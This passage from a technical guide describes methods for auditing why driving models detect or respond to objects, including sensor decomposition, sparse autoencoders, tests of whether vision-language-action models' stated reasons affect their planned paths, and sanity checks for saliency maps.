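An auditor may want to know whether the camera or the radar provided the evidence for a car. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for separating the sensors' contributions in a bird's-eye-view model that detects vehicles in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The method first runs the model on the complete input and records how strongly each unit passed its signal on. It then fixes those proportions, which makes the network linear, and calculates the output for each sensor separately. These outputs and a remainder that belongs to neither sensor add up exactly to the original output. For example, an output of 0.55 for the stopped car might consist of 0.10 from the camera, 0.40 from the radar and a remainder of 0.05.

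In one example, the model found a vehicle through radar, while the camera contributed only weakly to the output there. This would be useful in a dispute over whether a camera-only version of the same car should have detected the vehicle. But the radar's contribution of 0.40 isn't what the model would output with the camera covered, because the fixed proportions come from a run in which both sensors were working. To find that output, someone would have to rerun the original network with the camera covered.

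Park and colleagues tested the method by replacing the radar data with data from an unrelated scene. The radar part changed almost completely, while the camera part had a correlation of 1.00 with its earlier values. The camera result is weak evidence that the method works, because once the proportions are fixed, the calculation of the camera part doesn't use the radar data, so it could hardly have changed. The method also can't fully divide the output of attention layers, which multiply signals from different sensors.

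A related question is whether a model relies on the same evidence in simulated images as in real ones. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared 2,126 pairs of real and simulated frames of the same streets. They studied three outputs, with the weights frozen: a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for small changes that would move the output towards a target, then averaged the size of those changes within each part of the scene, such as road, building or car. This method uses the weights but doesn't identify learned features.

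Cars, poles and walls mattered more to the drivable-area prediction in the simulated images, and buildings mattered less. Safaei and colleagues conclude that matching outputs do not show that a model used the same evidence. A comparison like this could help an assessor judge whether a manufacturer's virtual tests are credible, as the new UN rules require. The steering maps may not explain much about the steering, because in a check on 50 simulated frames, the search typically stopped about 0.4 from a target that it was supposed to come within 0.08 of.

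### Sparse autoencoders

Dreyer and colleagues' method is less informative when a single channel responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by learning a new set of features from the network's activations. The network itself stays unchanged. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, slightly simplified, it computes

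z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, b is a learned offset, and E is a matrix that gives each feature a value. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, a rule that *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² across many inputs.

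Suppose four features have the values 2.1, 0.3, 1.4 and 0.2, and k is 2. The autoencoder keeps the two largest values, 2.1 and 1.4. The reconstruction is then 2.1 times the first feature's direction plus 1.4 times the third's, plus the offset. Because the autoencoder keeps so few features for each scene, training tends to make each one represent a recurring pattern. The patterns are not specified in advance, so the autoencoder may find some that an auditor would never have thought to test.

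A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each input its own feature, which would explain nothing. In their tests on language models, up to 90% of the features stopped activating during training without preventive measures. Reconstructions can also leave out information the model uses. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

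Names for features can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every example, but the feature doesn't activate on most other uses of the word. Similarly, a feature labelled "stopped vehicle" because of its 20 strongest scenes might respond only to white vans at junctions. An auditor would have to check scenes where the label applies but the feature doesn't activate. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point about vision models: the strongest examples aren't enough to justify a name, which also needs support from controlled interventions.

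### Inside two driving models

Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad. Both models score a set of candidate paths and choose the best one. GTRS has separate outputs, called scoring heads, for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other aspects of a path, while iPad predicts only an overall score. They placed the autoencoders just before the scoring stage, where one list of activations summarises the scene for each candidate path. Features there can show what influenced a score, but not how earlier layers detected a car ahead from the pixels.

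They tried several sizes of autoencoder on GTRS and reran the model with each one's reconstructions in place of the original activations. The driving score in the table comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, and covers safety, rule-following and progress. GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder.

| Features | Active at once | Variation reproduced | Match with speed, acceleration and route | Driving score |
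|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |

They chose the version with 256 features, mainly because its individual features corresponded most closely to the car's speed, acceleration and intended route. They also worried that larger versions would memorise scenes, since NAVSIM contains many frames from the same drives. A feature that responds to only one junction could look like a general feature for junctions. To check for this, an auditor should collect each feature's strongest examples from drives that were not in the autoencoder's training data.

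Inserting an autoencoder can change how well the model drives, so an auditor should not treat the modified model as the original. The chosen autoencoder reproduces 99.5% of the variation in the activations but lowers the driving score from 0.524 to 0.497. The largest autoencoder raises the score to 0.552, even with no features switched off. Small reconstruction errors can evidently change which path the model chooses, for better or worse. An auditor should therefore first check that the model still makes the disputed decision in the crash scene with the autoencoder inserted.

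To name the features, Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes that activated each one most strongly and grouped features that tended to activate together. Some groups corresponded to intersections, straight roads or following other vehicles. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. The researchers also made maps for individual features, using the same kind of relevance method as Dreyer and colleagues.

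In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but contributed negatively to the path GTRS chose, which went straight on. The activation showed that a left turn was possible, and the negative contribution fitted the decision not to take it. Comparing activation with contribution would also help with the stopped car. If a "car ahead" feature was inactive, the model probably hadn't recognised the car in the usual way. If the feature was active but barely affected the chosen path, the problem came later in the model's processing.

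Motzkus and Bernhard also removed individual inputs. Removing iPad's rear camera did not change the features, and they found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. A list of the car's sensors would therefore misrepresent which ones iPad uses. They suspect that the training data never required the rear view, and that other models trained on NAVSIM may not use it either.

### Patching one feature

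Motzkus and Bernhard measure a feature's effect on a scoring head using activation patching, which replaces the feature's value with its average across the dataset and reruns the rest of the model. Suppose a "car ahead" feature averages 0.4 but is 1.6 in one scene, where the traffic-light head outputs 0.90. The auditor sets the feature to 0.4, leaves the others unchanged and reruns the scoring stage. If the head now outputs 0.82, the feature had an effect of 0.08 in that scene.

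Over many scenes, the effect of feature i is

Iᵢ = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ replaced by z̄ᵢ)|

where f is the output of the head, z is the list of feature values, and z̄ᵢ is the average value of feature i. The vertical bars remove the sign of each change. If patching lowers the output by 0.08 in one scene, raises it by 0.06 in another and lowers it by 0.01 in a third, the effect is 0.05. With the signs kept, the average would be only 0.01. An auditor needs both numbers, because a feature that always raises a score is very different from one whose effect depends on the scene.

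Patching every feature in every scene takes many runs. Attribution patching takes fewer because it estimates each feature's effect by multiplying the gradient of the output by the feature's distance from its average. If the gradient in the first scene is 0.05, the estimate is 0.05 × (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.06, while the measured effect is 0.08. The estimate is inexact because the gradient can change between 0.4 and 1.6. Motzkus and Bernhard use it to choose a shortlist of features, which they then patch.

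Changing one feature at a time can make each look unimportant if several carry the same information. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that their "car ahead" features are partly redundant, so when one is set to its average, the model may still detect the car through another. An auditor should also patch such features as a group.

### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

Together, the "car ahead" features that Motzkus and Bernhard analysed affected every scoring head, although some mattered only to particular heads. Much of this makes sense, since a car ahead limits progress and its route usually lies within the drivable area. The features had more influence on the collision heads for paths that would probably hit the car.

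Feature 58's influence on the traffic-light head is harder to justify. The feature responds to a close car ahead, yet it affected the score for obeying traffic lights. The researchers attribute this to a learned correlation, because drivers often come close to the car in front at junctions with lights. A model that relied too much on this correlation might judge a red light differently when no car is waiting.

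Their experiment doesn't establish that this happens. They calculated the effects from the ten scenes that activated each feature most strongly, which may be unusual. GTRS already scores 0.999 for traffic lights on the benchmark, so any harm from the shortcut is too rare to notice there. An auditor could test for the shortcut by taking scenes with a red light, removing the car in front, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to choose a path through the junction.

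In a separate experiment, Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three features by setting them to zero rather than to their averages. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it.

| Measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
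| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The model became safer by almost every measure but made much less progress. Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the score, so the gain is more fairly measured from the original 0.524, which makes it 0.069 rather than 0.096. The three features clearly affected the model's choices, and the improvement required no retraining.

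The result is weaker as an explanation, because Motzkus and Bernhard describe how the three features affect the scores but not what they respond to in a scene. An auditor would know that feature 177 makes the model drive worse, but not whether it represents open road, a type of junction or a mixture of things. Some of the gain may also come from slower driving. A useful control would be to switch off other sets of three equally influential features and see how often the score rises by as much.

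NAVSIM evaluates planned paths on recorded drives rather than in a car on the road, and neither GTRS nor iPad runs in production vehicles. The features are specific to these networks, so finding a traffic-light shortcut in GTRS gives an auditor a reason to test for one in a commercial system, but it isn't evidence that the commercial system has one.

### From a feature to a prediction

A convincing explanation should predict what the model will do when the scene changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own small planner, which uses a single front camera. Their autoencoder has 384 features, with 24 active at once, so it is considerably sparser than the one Motzkus and Bernhard chose.

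Without labels, groups of features distinguished with 98.3% accuracy between scenes where the planned route went straight, left or right. But the model receives the route as an input, along with the car's recent motion, so this information could have come from those inputs rather than the camera.

Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the model's features depended on the image by running 9,000 images through it with every combination of three routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and combinations of the image with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds or so did not depend on the image. An auditor who found a "slow driving" feature in such a model could easily mistake a copy of the speedometer reading for perception of a hazard.

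They then edited images to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Next, they increased each of the most responsive features directly and measured whether the model planned to brake harder. If a feature rises when a pedestrian appears, and the model uses it to brake for pedestrians, increasing that feature should make the model brake harder.

The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17. Gagvani and colleagues describe the relationship as consistently positive but moderate, though it seems weaker than moderate. For most of these features, responding to a pedestrian was a very poor predictor of whether they made the model brake. A few features did have reliable effects. Increasing feature 137 led to more braking in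 all 64 scenes the researchers tested for it.

Some of the mismatch may come from the edited images. In one case, the editing software added an oddly placed stop sign, distorted the scene and deleted several parked cars. An auditor would need to inspect the edited images and discard those with unintended changes before drawing conclusions.

### Limits in an audit

Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible. This matters most when an auditor can't find a feature, such as one for flashing lights. The model may not have learned it, but the autoencoder could also have spread it across several features or left it out of the reconstruction. Maps for individual features are no better than other attribution maps at showing the effects of weather or lighting. In GTRS, they can also show high relevance in the centre of the image simply because of how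 the network processes the image.

An autoencoder at one layer covers only part of the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, discusses newer tools called transcoders and crosscoders for analysing features across several layers. These could help an auditor trace how the model processes a stopped car, from an early visual feature to a planned path.

Findings about features also go out of date when the manufacturer retrains the network. The old autoencoder may no longer reconstruct the new activations well, and feature 58 may no longer respond to cars ahead. To check whether an update removed a shortcut, an auditor would have to identify the features again or use the edited-scene test, which works on both versions and doesn't require named features.

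## Reading a driving model's own account in words

Before editing a scene and rerunning the model, an auditor needs an idea of what to edit. Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), can help because they produce a sentence along with the planned path. The sentence describes the scene or gives a reason for a manoeuvre. For the stopped car, it might be "Slow down due to the stopped vehicle ahead". However, the sentence may have little to do with the computation that chose the path.

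### From images to a sentence and a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an open model that several research groups have tested, has three main parts. A vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. A language model reads these tokens together with a written prompt and the car's recent motion, then writes a reason. An action expert then refines random noise into a series of accelerations and curvatures that define the path.

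*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert uses the language model's stored activity for the images, the prompt and the car's motion, as well as the sentence. The path can therefore respond to something in the images that the sentence leaves out or gets wrong.

The two outputs also have separate training targets. The language model learns to reproduce reference explanations, while the action expert learns to reproduce recorded driving. Neither target penalises a sentence that doesn't match the path.

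Another AI model often writes the reference explanations. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the images, a description of the scene and the path a human driver took, and asked it to explain the driver's choice. Such examples don't describe the computation of the model being trained, so it learns to write plausible reasons for somebody else's driving.

Producing the action and the explanation in the same run stops the explanation from going out of date, but doesn't make it true. In *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) argue that XYZ-Drive avoids mismatches because it produces both together, computing steering and speed from one token and starting its written reasoning from another. But their training objective covers only accuracy, smoothness and collisions, not whether the explanation is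 true.

### Taking the images away

If a model's answers about a scene depend on the images, they should get worse without them. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about road scenes. They gave 12 models clean images, black images, and images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog or a failed camera.

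On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, GPT-4o got 59.0% right with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, below the 33% expected from guessing. People got 93.3% right with clean images. GPT-4o could do well without images partly because the questions named the camera and the object's position in the frame, which can be enough for an informed guess.

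An auditor should be more worried that the models kept writing plausible explanations for scenes they couldn't see. They seldom mentioned a problem with the images unless the question mentioned one. When the question did, some models replied that they could not tell, and LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on snowy images fell by 32 percentage points. So the wording of a question can greatly change the answer.

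DriveBench tests older models' answers, not their planned paths. Song and colleagues tested planned paths by training several versions of one model on about 50,000 scenes, leaving out different information each time. The scores below are for three seconds of simulated driving.

| Reasoning text | Images | Recent motion and route | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 92.6 |
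| No | No | Yes | 92.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 79.2 |

The version without images or reasoning drove as well as the complete one. This result reflects the test as well as the model, since a car's recent motion usually predicts its next three seconds well. Recent motion is a poor guide when a stopped car is in the lane, and a high average score is little evidence that the model handles that case.

### Rewriting the reason

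A more direct test is to keep the images the same, change the model's stated reason and see whether the path changes. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the driving score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. However, an average score can stay the same even if many individual paths change.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared individual paths from four models. The researchers deleted the text, had a language model rewrite its decision, or inserted a decision from another scene. One rewrite changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". Any change of wording can move the path slightly, so they also measured the effect of paraphrasing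 each text and subtracted it. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift in metres.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

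Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. With Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, changing the text to state a contrary decision altered the path, but deleting the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, presumably because the images and recent motion already supported the original decision.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text and the path are only weakly connected, since even the most effective change to the text's meaning moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison, though. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could determine whether a car clears a stopped vehicle.

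In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) got a different result for the same model. When they inserted five contradictory reasons, including an order to brake for a red light, Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. But they tested only one scene, from a dataset whose format differs from the model's usual input. Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events in the model's native format, so their result deserves more weight.

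Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. This measure may underestimate how well Alpamayo-1.5's text matches its path, because the text often describes small nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left and then returns to its lane can end up on either side.

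The AutoVLA result shows why agreement between a model's text and its path is weak evidence that the path depends on the text. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, yet changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path can follow it without either depending on the other.

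Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recorded sideways motion, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right. The planned path switched direction, but the written explanation still gave correct reasons for the original direction. They found this contradiction in every sample they inspected from one of their models.

### Removing the object that the text names

A sentence can correctly name the cause of a manoeuvre even if the path doesn't depend on the sentence. For example, the language model and the action expert might both respond to a stopped car. To test this, the auditor has to remove the car from the images.

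Manalu and colleagues did this for 425 objects given as reasons in the text from three of the models. In every case, the new text no longer treated the object as present, but the path did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while the path stayed almost the same. The text seems to be better evidence of what the model registered than of why it chose the path.

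Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, ran a larger removal study on an earlier version, Alpamayo 1. They used an image generator to remove one object at a time from 210 street scenes, producing 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. For each image, they sampled several paths and averaged them, then measured how far the average path moved between the original and edited images.

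Some of the results make sense. Removing a bus moved the path by an average of 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48 and a car by 0.35. Red lights had a larger effect (0.76 metres) than green ones (0.23). But in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and the ranking of objects within a scene was unstable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects stayed in the top three.

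Panda and colleagues suggest that the model combines cues from the whole scene and seldom relies on a single object. If so, a sentence that gives one object as the reason will often be incomplete. Random variation could also explain much of the instability, so an auditor should first run the same unedited image with different seeds and measure how much the path changes. The setup was unusual for Alpamayo, because the researchers blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image.

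The study did not examine Alpamayo's sentences, so it doesn't show whether they named the most influential objects. Comparing the sentences with the effects of removing objects would be a useful audit. If the text gives the stopped car as the reason for braking, removing that car should move the path more than removing a parked car across the street.

### What the text is good for

Text can express what an attribution map cannot, for example that the vehicle ahead has no lights on. It can also describe a relationship, such as giving way to a pedestrian who is about to cross.

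Text is also easy to search. If a manufacturer stored the sentences from thousands of drives, an auditor could find every mention of a stopped vehicle and check whether the car slowed. The auditor could also compare the sentences with logged detections to find drives in which the car detected a stopped vehicle but the text omitted it. An omission is weak evidence of a perception failure, though, because a model that writes only one sentence has to leave out most of the scene.

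Developers can also train a driving model so that its text and path agree. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) built a second model, Pinocchio, to check for contradictions between the scene, the text and the path. They used its results as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. They trained the driving model on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

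| Training | Passed all consistency checks | Stated reason matched path | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

Training for consistency clearly worked by this measure, though it slightly reduced accuracy. However, Gemini both graded the results and supplied the labels for training Pinocchio, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. In a harder test, the researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Pinocchio responded properly in both its text and its path in only 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is about two scenes, too few to establish an improvement.

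Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could choose its path in some other way and still write a matching reason. Training for consistency could even make an auditor's work harder. A reason that contradicts the path is an obvious warning, and training removes the contradiction even if the reason is still false.

The two Alpamayo models in Manalu and colleagues' study provide some evidence that training can make the path depend more on the text. The models have the same architecture, but only Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. Giving it a decision from another scene moved its path by 0.48 metres, compared with 0.07 metres for Alpamayo-R1. According to Chembu and colleagues, the reward included agreement between the reasoning and the path, but also the quality of each, so rewarding agreement may not explain the whole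 difference. Song and colleagues rewarded accurate paths and a set text format but not agreement, and saw no improvement in driving.

### Using the text in an audit

An auditor should treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by intervention. Suppose the model slows down and its explanation is that a car has stopped with its hazard lights flashing. The auditor can edit out the lights, leave the car in place and rerun the model with the same random seeds. If the path stays the same, the lights probably didn't matter in that scene, even if the new explanation no longer mentions them. The auditor can then remove the whole car to test whether the car itself mattered.

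An auditor can separately test whether the path depends on the text by rewriting the sentence. This requires a paraphrase as a control and a way to insert text before the model computes the path. An outside auditor would usually have to get that access from the manufacturer.

The text can change with the model, the prompt and chance, so the auditor should record the following with every sentence:

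- **Model version:** the weights and the code that ran them, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each.
- **Prompt:** the exact wording, including any driving instruction. Alpamayo's prompt asks for the reasoning first and then the path, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026).
- **Other inputs:** the cameras, the number of frames and the car's recent motion.
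- **Sampling settings:** the random seed, the number of paths, and the temperature and top-p, which control how much the choice of words varies. Alpamayo generates one path by default, but users can raise the number.
- **Outputs:** the complete text and path from every run, with a note of whether they came from the car's log or a later rerun.

Only a log entry directly records the text the model generated on the road. If the car didn't store that text, the auditor should rerun the model with several random seeds and report how often each reason appears. A reason that appears in two runs out of ten is a much weaker lead than one that appears in all ten.

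## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Three explanations of why the stopped car scored 0.55 could all agree and still be wrong: a sentence that gives the hazard lights as the reason, an attribution map that is bright around them, and a learned feature that responds to them. How convincing an explanation looks is a poor test of whether it is true. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the traced outlines. A neat outline of a stopped car would persuade most people that the network had relied on the car, but an edge detector can produce one without using the network.

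An auditor can run four checks before relying on an explanation, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The map ignores what the network learned | Whether the map marks the right evidence |
| Delete or restore the marked regions | The score depends little on those regions | Whether the altered image itself upset the network |
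| Plant a known fault | The method misses faults of that kind | Whether it would find a fault nobody suspected |
| Repeat with other methods and settings | The conclusion depends on somebody's choices | Whether all the methods share an error |

### Randomise the weights

To test a map, the auditor replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and makes the map again. The randomised network can't recognise anything, so if the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

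Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of several classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image itself shows up in the map. But the pattern of positive and negative contributions stopped resembling the original map almost immediately. An auditor should therefore compare the signed numbers rather than judge by eye.

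The same paper also describes a test that compares the maps with those from a copy of the network trained on shuffled labels. That copy can memorise its training images but can only guess on new ones. An outside auditor can seldom run this test, because it requires the training data and a full training run.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. For weight randomisation, they combined three detectors with four gradient methods and scored how the maps changed on six visual criteria, with 7 as the best total. The scores depended more on the detector than on the method. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1.

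The test results depend partly on the detector's design. EfficientDet-D0 lacks the units in which guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, so the method behaves like plain gradients on that detector. Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that persisted as the weights changed. A manufacturer therefore can't defend a map on the grounds that the method passed on another detector.

The study used only 15 images for this test, and its interpretations of the results conflict. According to one passage, every method passed because all the maps changed to some extent, but according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passed. Before making any maps, an auditor should decide how much change counts as a pass.

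Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some failures on sanity checks come from the tasks used in the test, not from the explanation methods. Guided backpropagation passes their modified version of the test.

Passing a test that randomizes the model's weights tells us much less about an explanation method than failing it does. Petsiuk and colleagues found that D-RISE passed, since its maps became unintelligible when the weights were random. But almost any method that uses only a model's outputs should pass, because random outputs give meaningless maps.

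Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) show in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* how little a pass can mean in practice. Their Grad-CAM maps for two chest X-ray classifiers passed easily. The researchers then tested whether maps concentrated on the chest were more common for correct findings than for wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the maps for one classifier scored 0.48 at the hospital that supplied its training data, while the classifier's own confidence scored 0.65. At two hospitals in Vietnam the maps scored 0.62, so the relationship had reversed. Adding the maps to the confidence measures never improved error detection by more than 0.011. These results don't show that the maps were unfaithful, since a map can faithfully describe a wrong decision, but they do show that a map centred on the stopped car is no evidence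 that the detector handled the car correctly.

Sparse autoencoders need a randomisation check too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a 2025 paper on language models, found that features from networks with random weights could get interpretability ratings close to those from trained networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept parts of the autoencoder itself at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to a language model's behaviour, against 0.72 for normal ones.

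They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the TopK design recovered 43%. The numbers may differ for driving models, but Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoder reproducing 99.5% of the variation doesn't by itself show that it found the features GTRS uses.

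### Delete and restore the marked regions

A deletion test hides the regions that a map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Suppose an auditor does this for the stopped car, and then again while hiding regions in random order:

| Share of the image hidden | Score, map's order | Score, random order |
|---|---|---|
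| 0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Joining the points with straight lines and taking the average height of each curve gives 0.175 for the map and 0.391 for the random order. The 0.175 would mean very little on its own, but comparing it with the random order shows that the map clearly found regions that matter more than average.

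Unlike a deletion test, an insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a higher average is better. The size of a method's advantage can differ between the two tests. On YOLOv3, Petsiuk and colleagues found that D-RISE barely beat plain gradients on deletion (0.044 against 0.046) but clearly beat them on insertion (0.56 against 0.46).

Deletion results are hard to compare between objects because they depend on the starting score. If a second car starts at 0.90 and its score falls in the same proportions, its average is 0.286, so its map looks less faithful than the first car's even though it is just as good. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured this effect on 600 pedestrians from two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. The correlation between the deletion result and the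 starting score was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD.

Dividing each curve by its starting score would give both cars the same value, 0.318. But Florez-Zela found this correction unstable when the starting score is very low, as it often is for a missed object. If a car starts at 0.02, a random change of 0.01 is half the starting score. Comparing objects with similar starting scores is safer. When Florez-Zela did so, D-RISE maps were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD across the middle range of scores. A manufacturer that validated its maps on one city's roads would need to validate them again for the roads where a crash happened.

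A more basic problem with masking is that a detector's training images probably included no road scenes with black squares in them, so its score may fall because the masked image looks strange and not because the hidden region mattered. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried different ways of hiding regions in deletion tests on a breast MRI classifier, where lower numbers are better.

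| Order of deletion | Black fill | Darkest value in the scan | White fill | Removed inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, random deletion did almost as well as the best methods and slightly better than HiResCAM, apparently because blacking out any regions sharply lowered the classifier's confidence. When the researchers made the network ignore the hidden patches, the best methods did much better than random deletion. The black fill was darker than anything in the scans, so this is an extreme case, but the choice of fill also changed which method ranked first.

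Removing patches inside the network works only for transformers and requires access to the internals. Poolpol and colleagues also discuss a benchmark that retrains the network on images without the marked regions, so that images with gaps no longer differ from its training data. This benchmark is less useful in an audit because the retrained network isn't the one that was in the car.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that a deletion test also favours methods that use the same fill internally. Florez-Zela's test blackens regions, as D-RISE does when it makes its maps. This shared fill may explain some of the gap between D-RISE's score of 0.112 and the 0.350 scored by EigenCAM, which doesn't use masks.

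### Plant a known fault

Nobody knows in advance which evidence a commercial detector uses, so there is no correct map to compare an explanation with. Researchers can create one by planting a fault in a detector. Petsiuk and colleagues ran a test of this kind with coloured dots, but they knew what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned to rely on the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the class trained with the cue. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% switched and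 as normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that marked only the cue. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is a moderate match. These are the results for hand X-rays that contained the tag:
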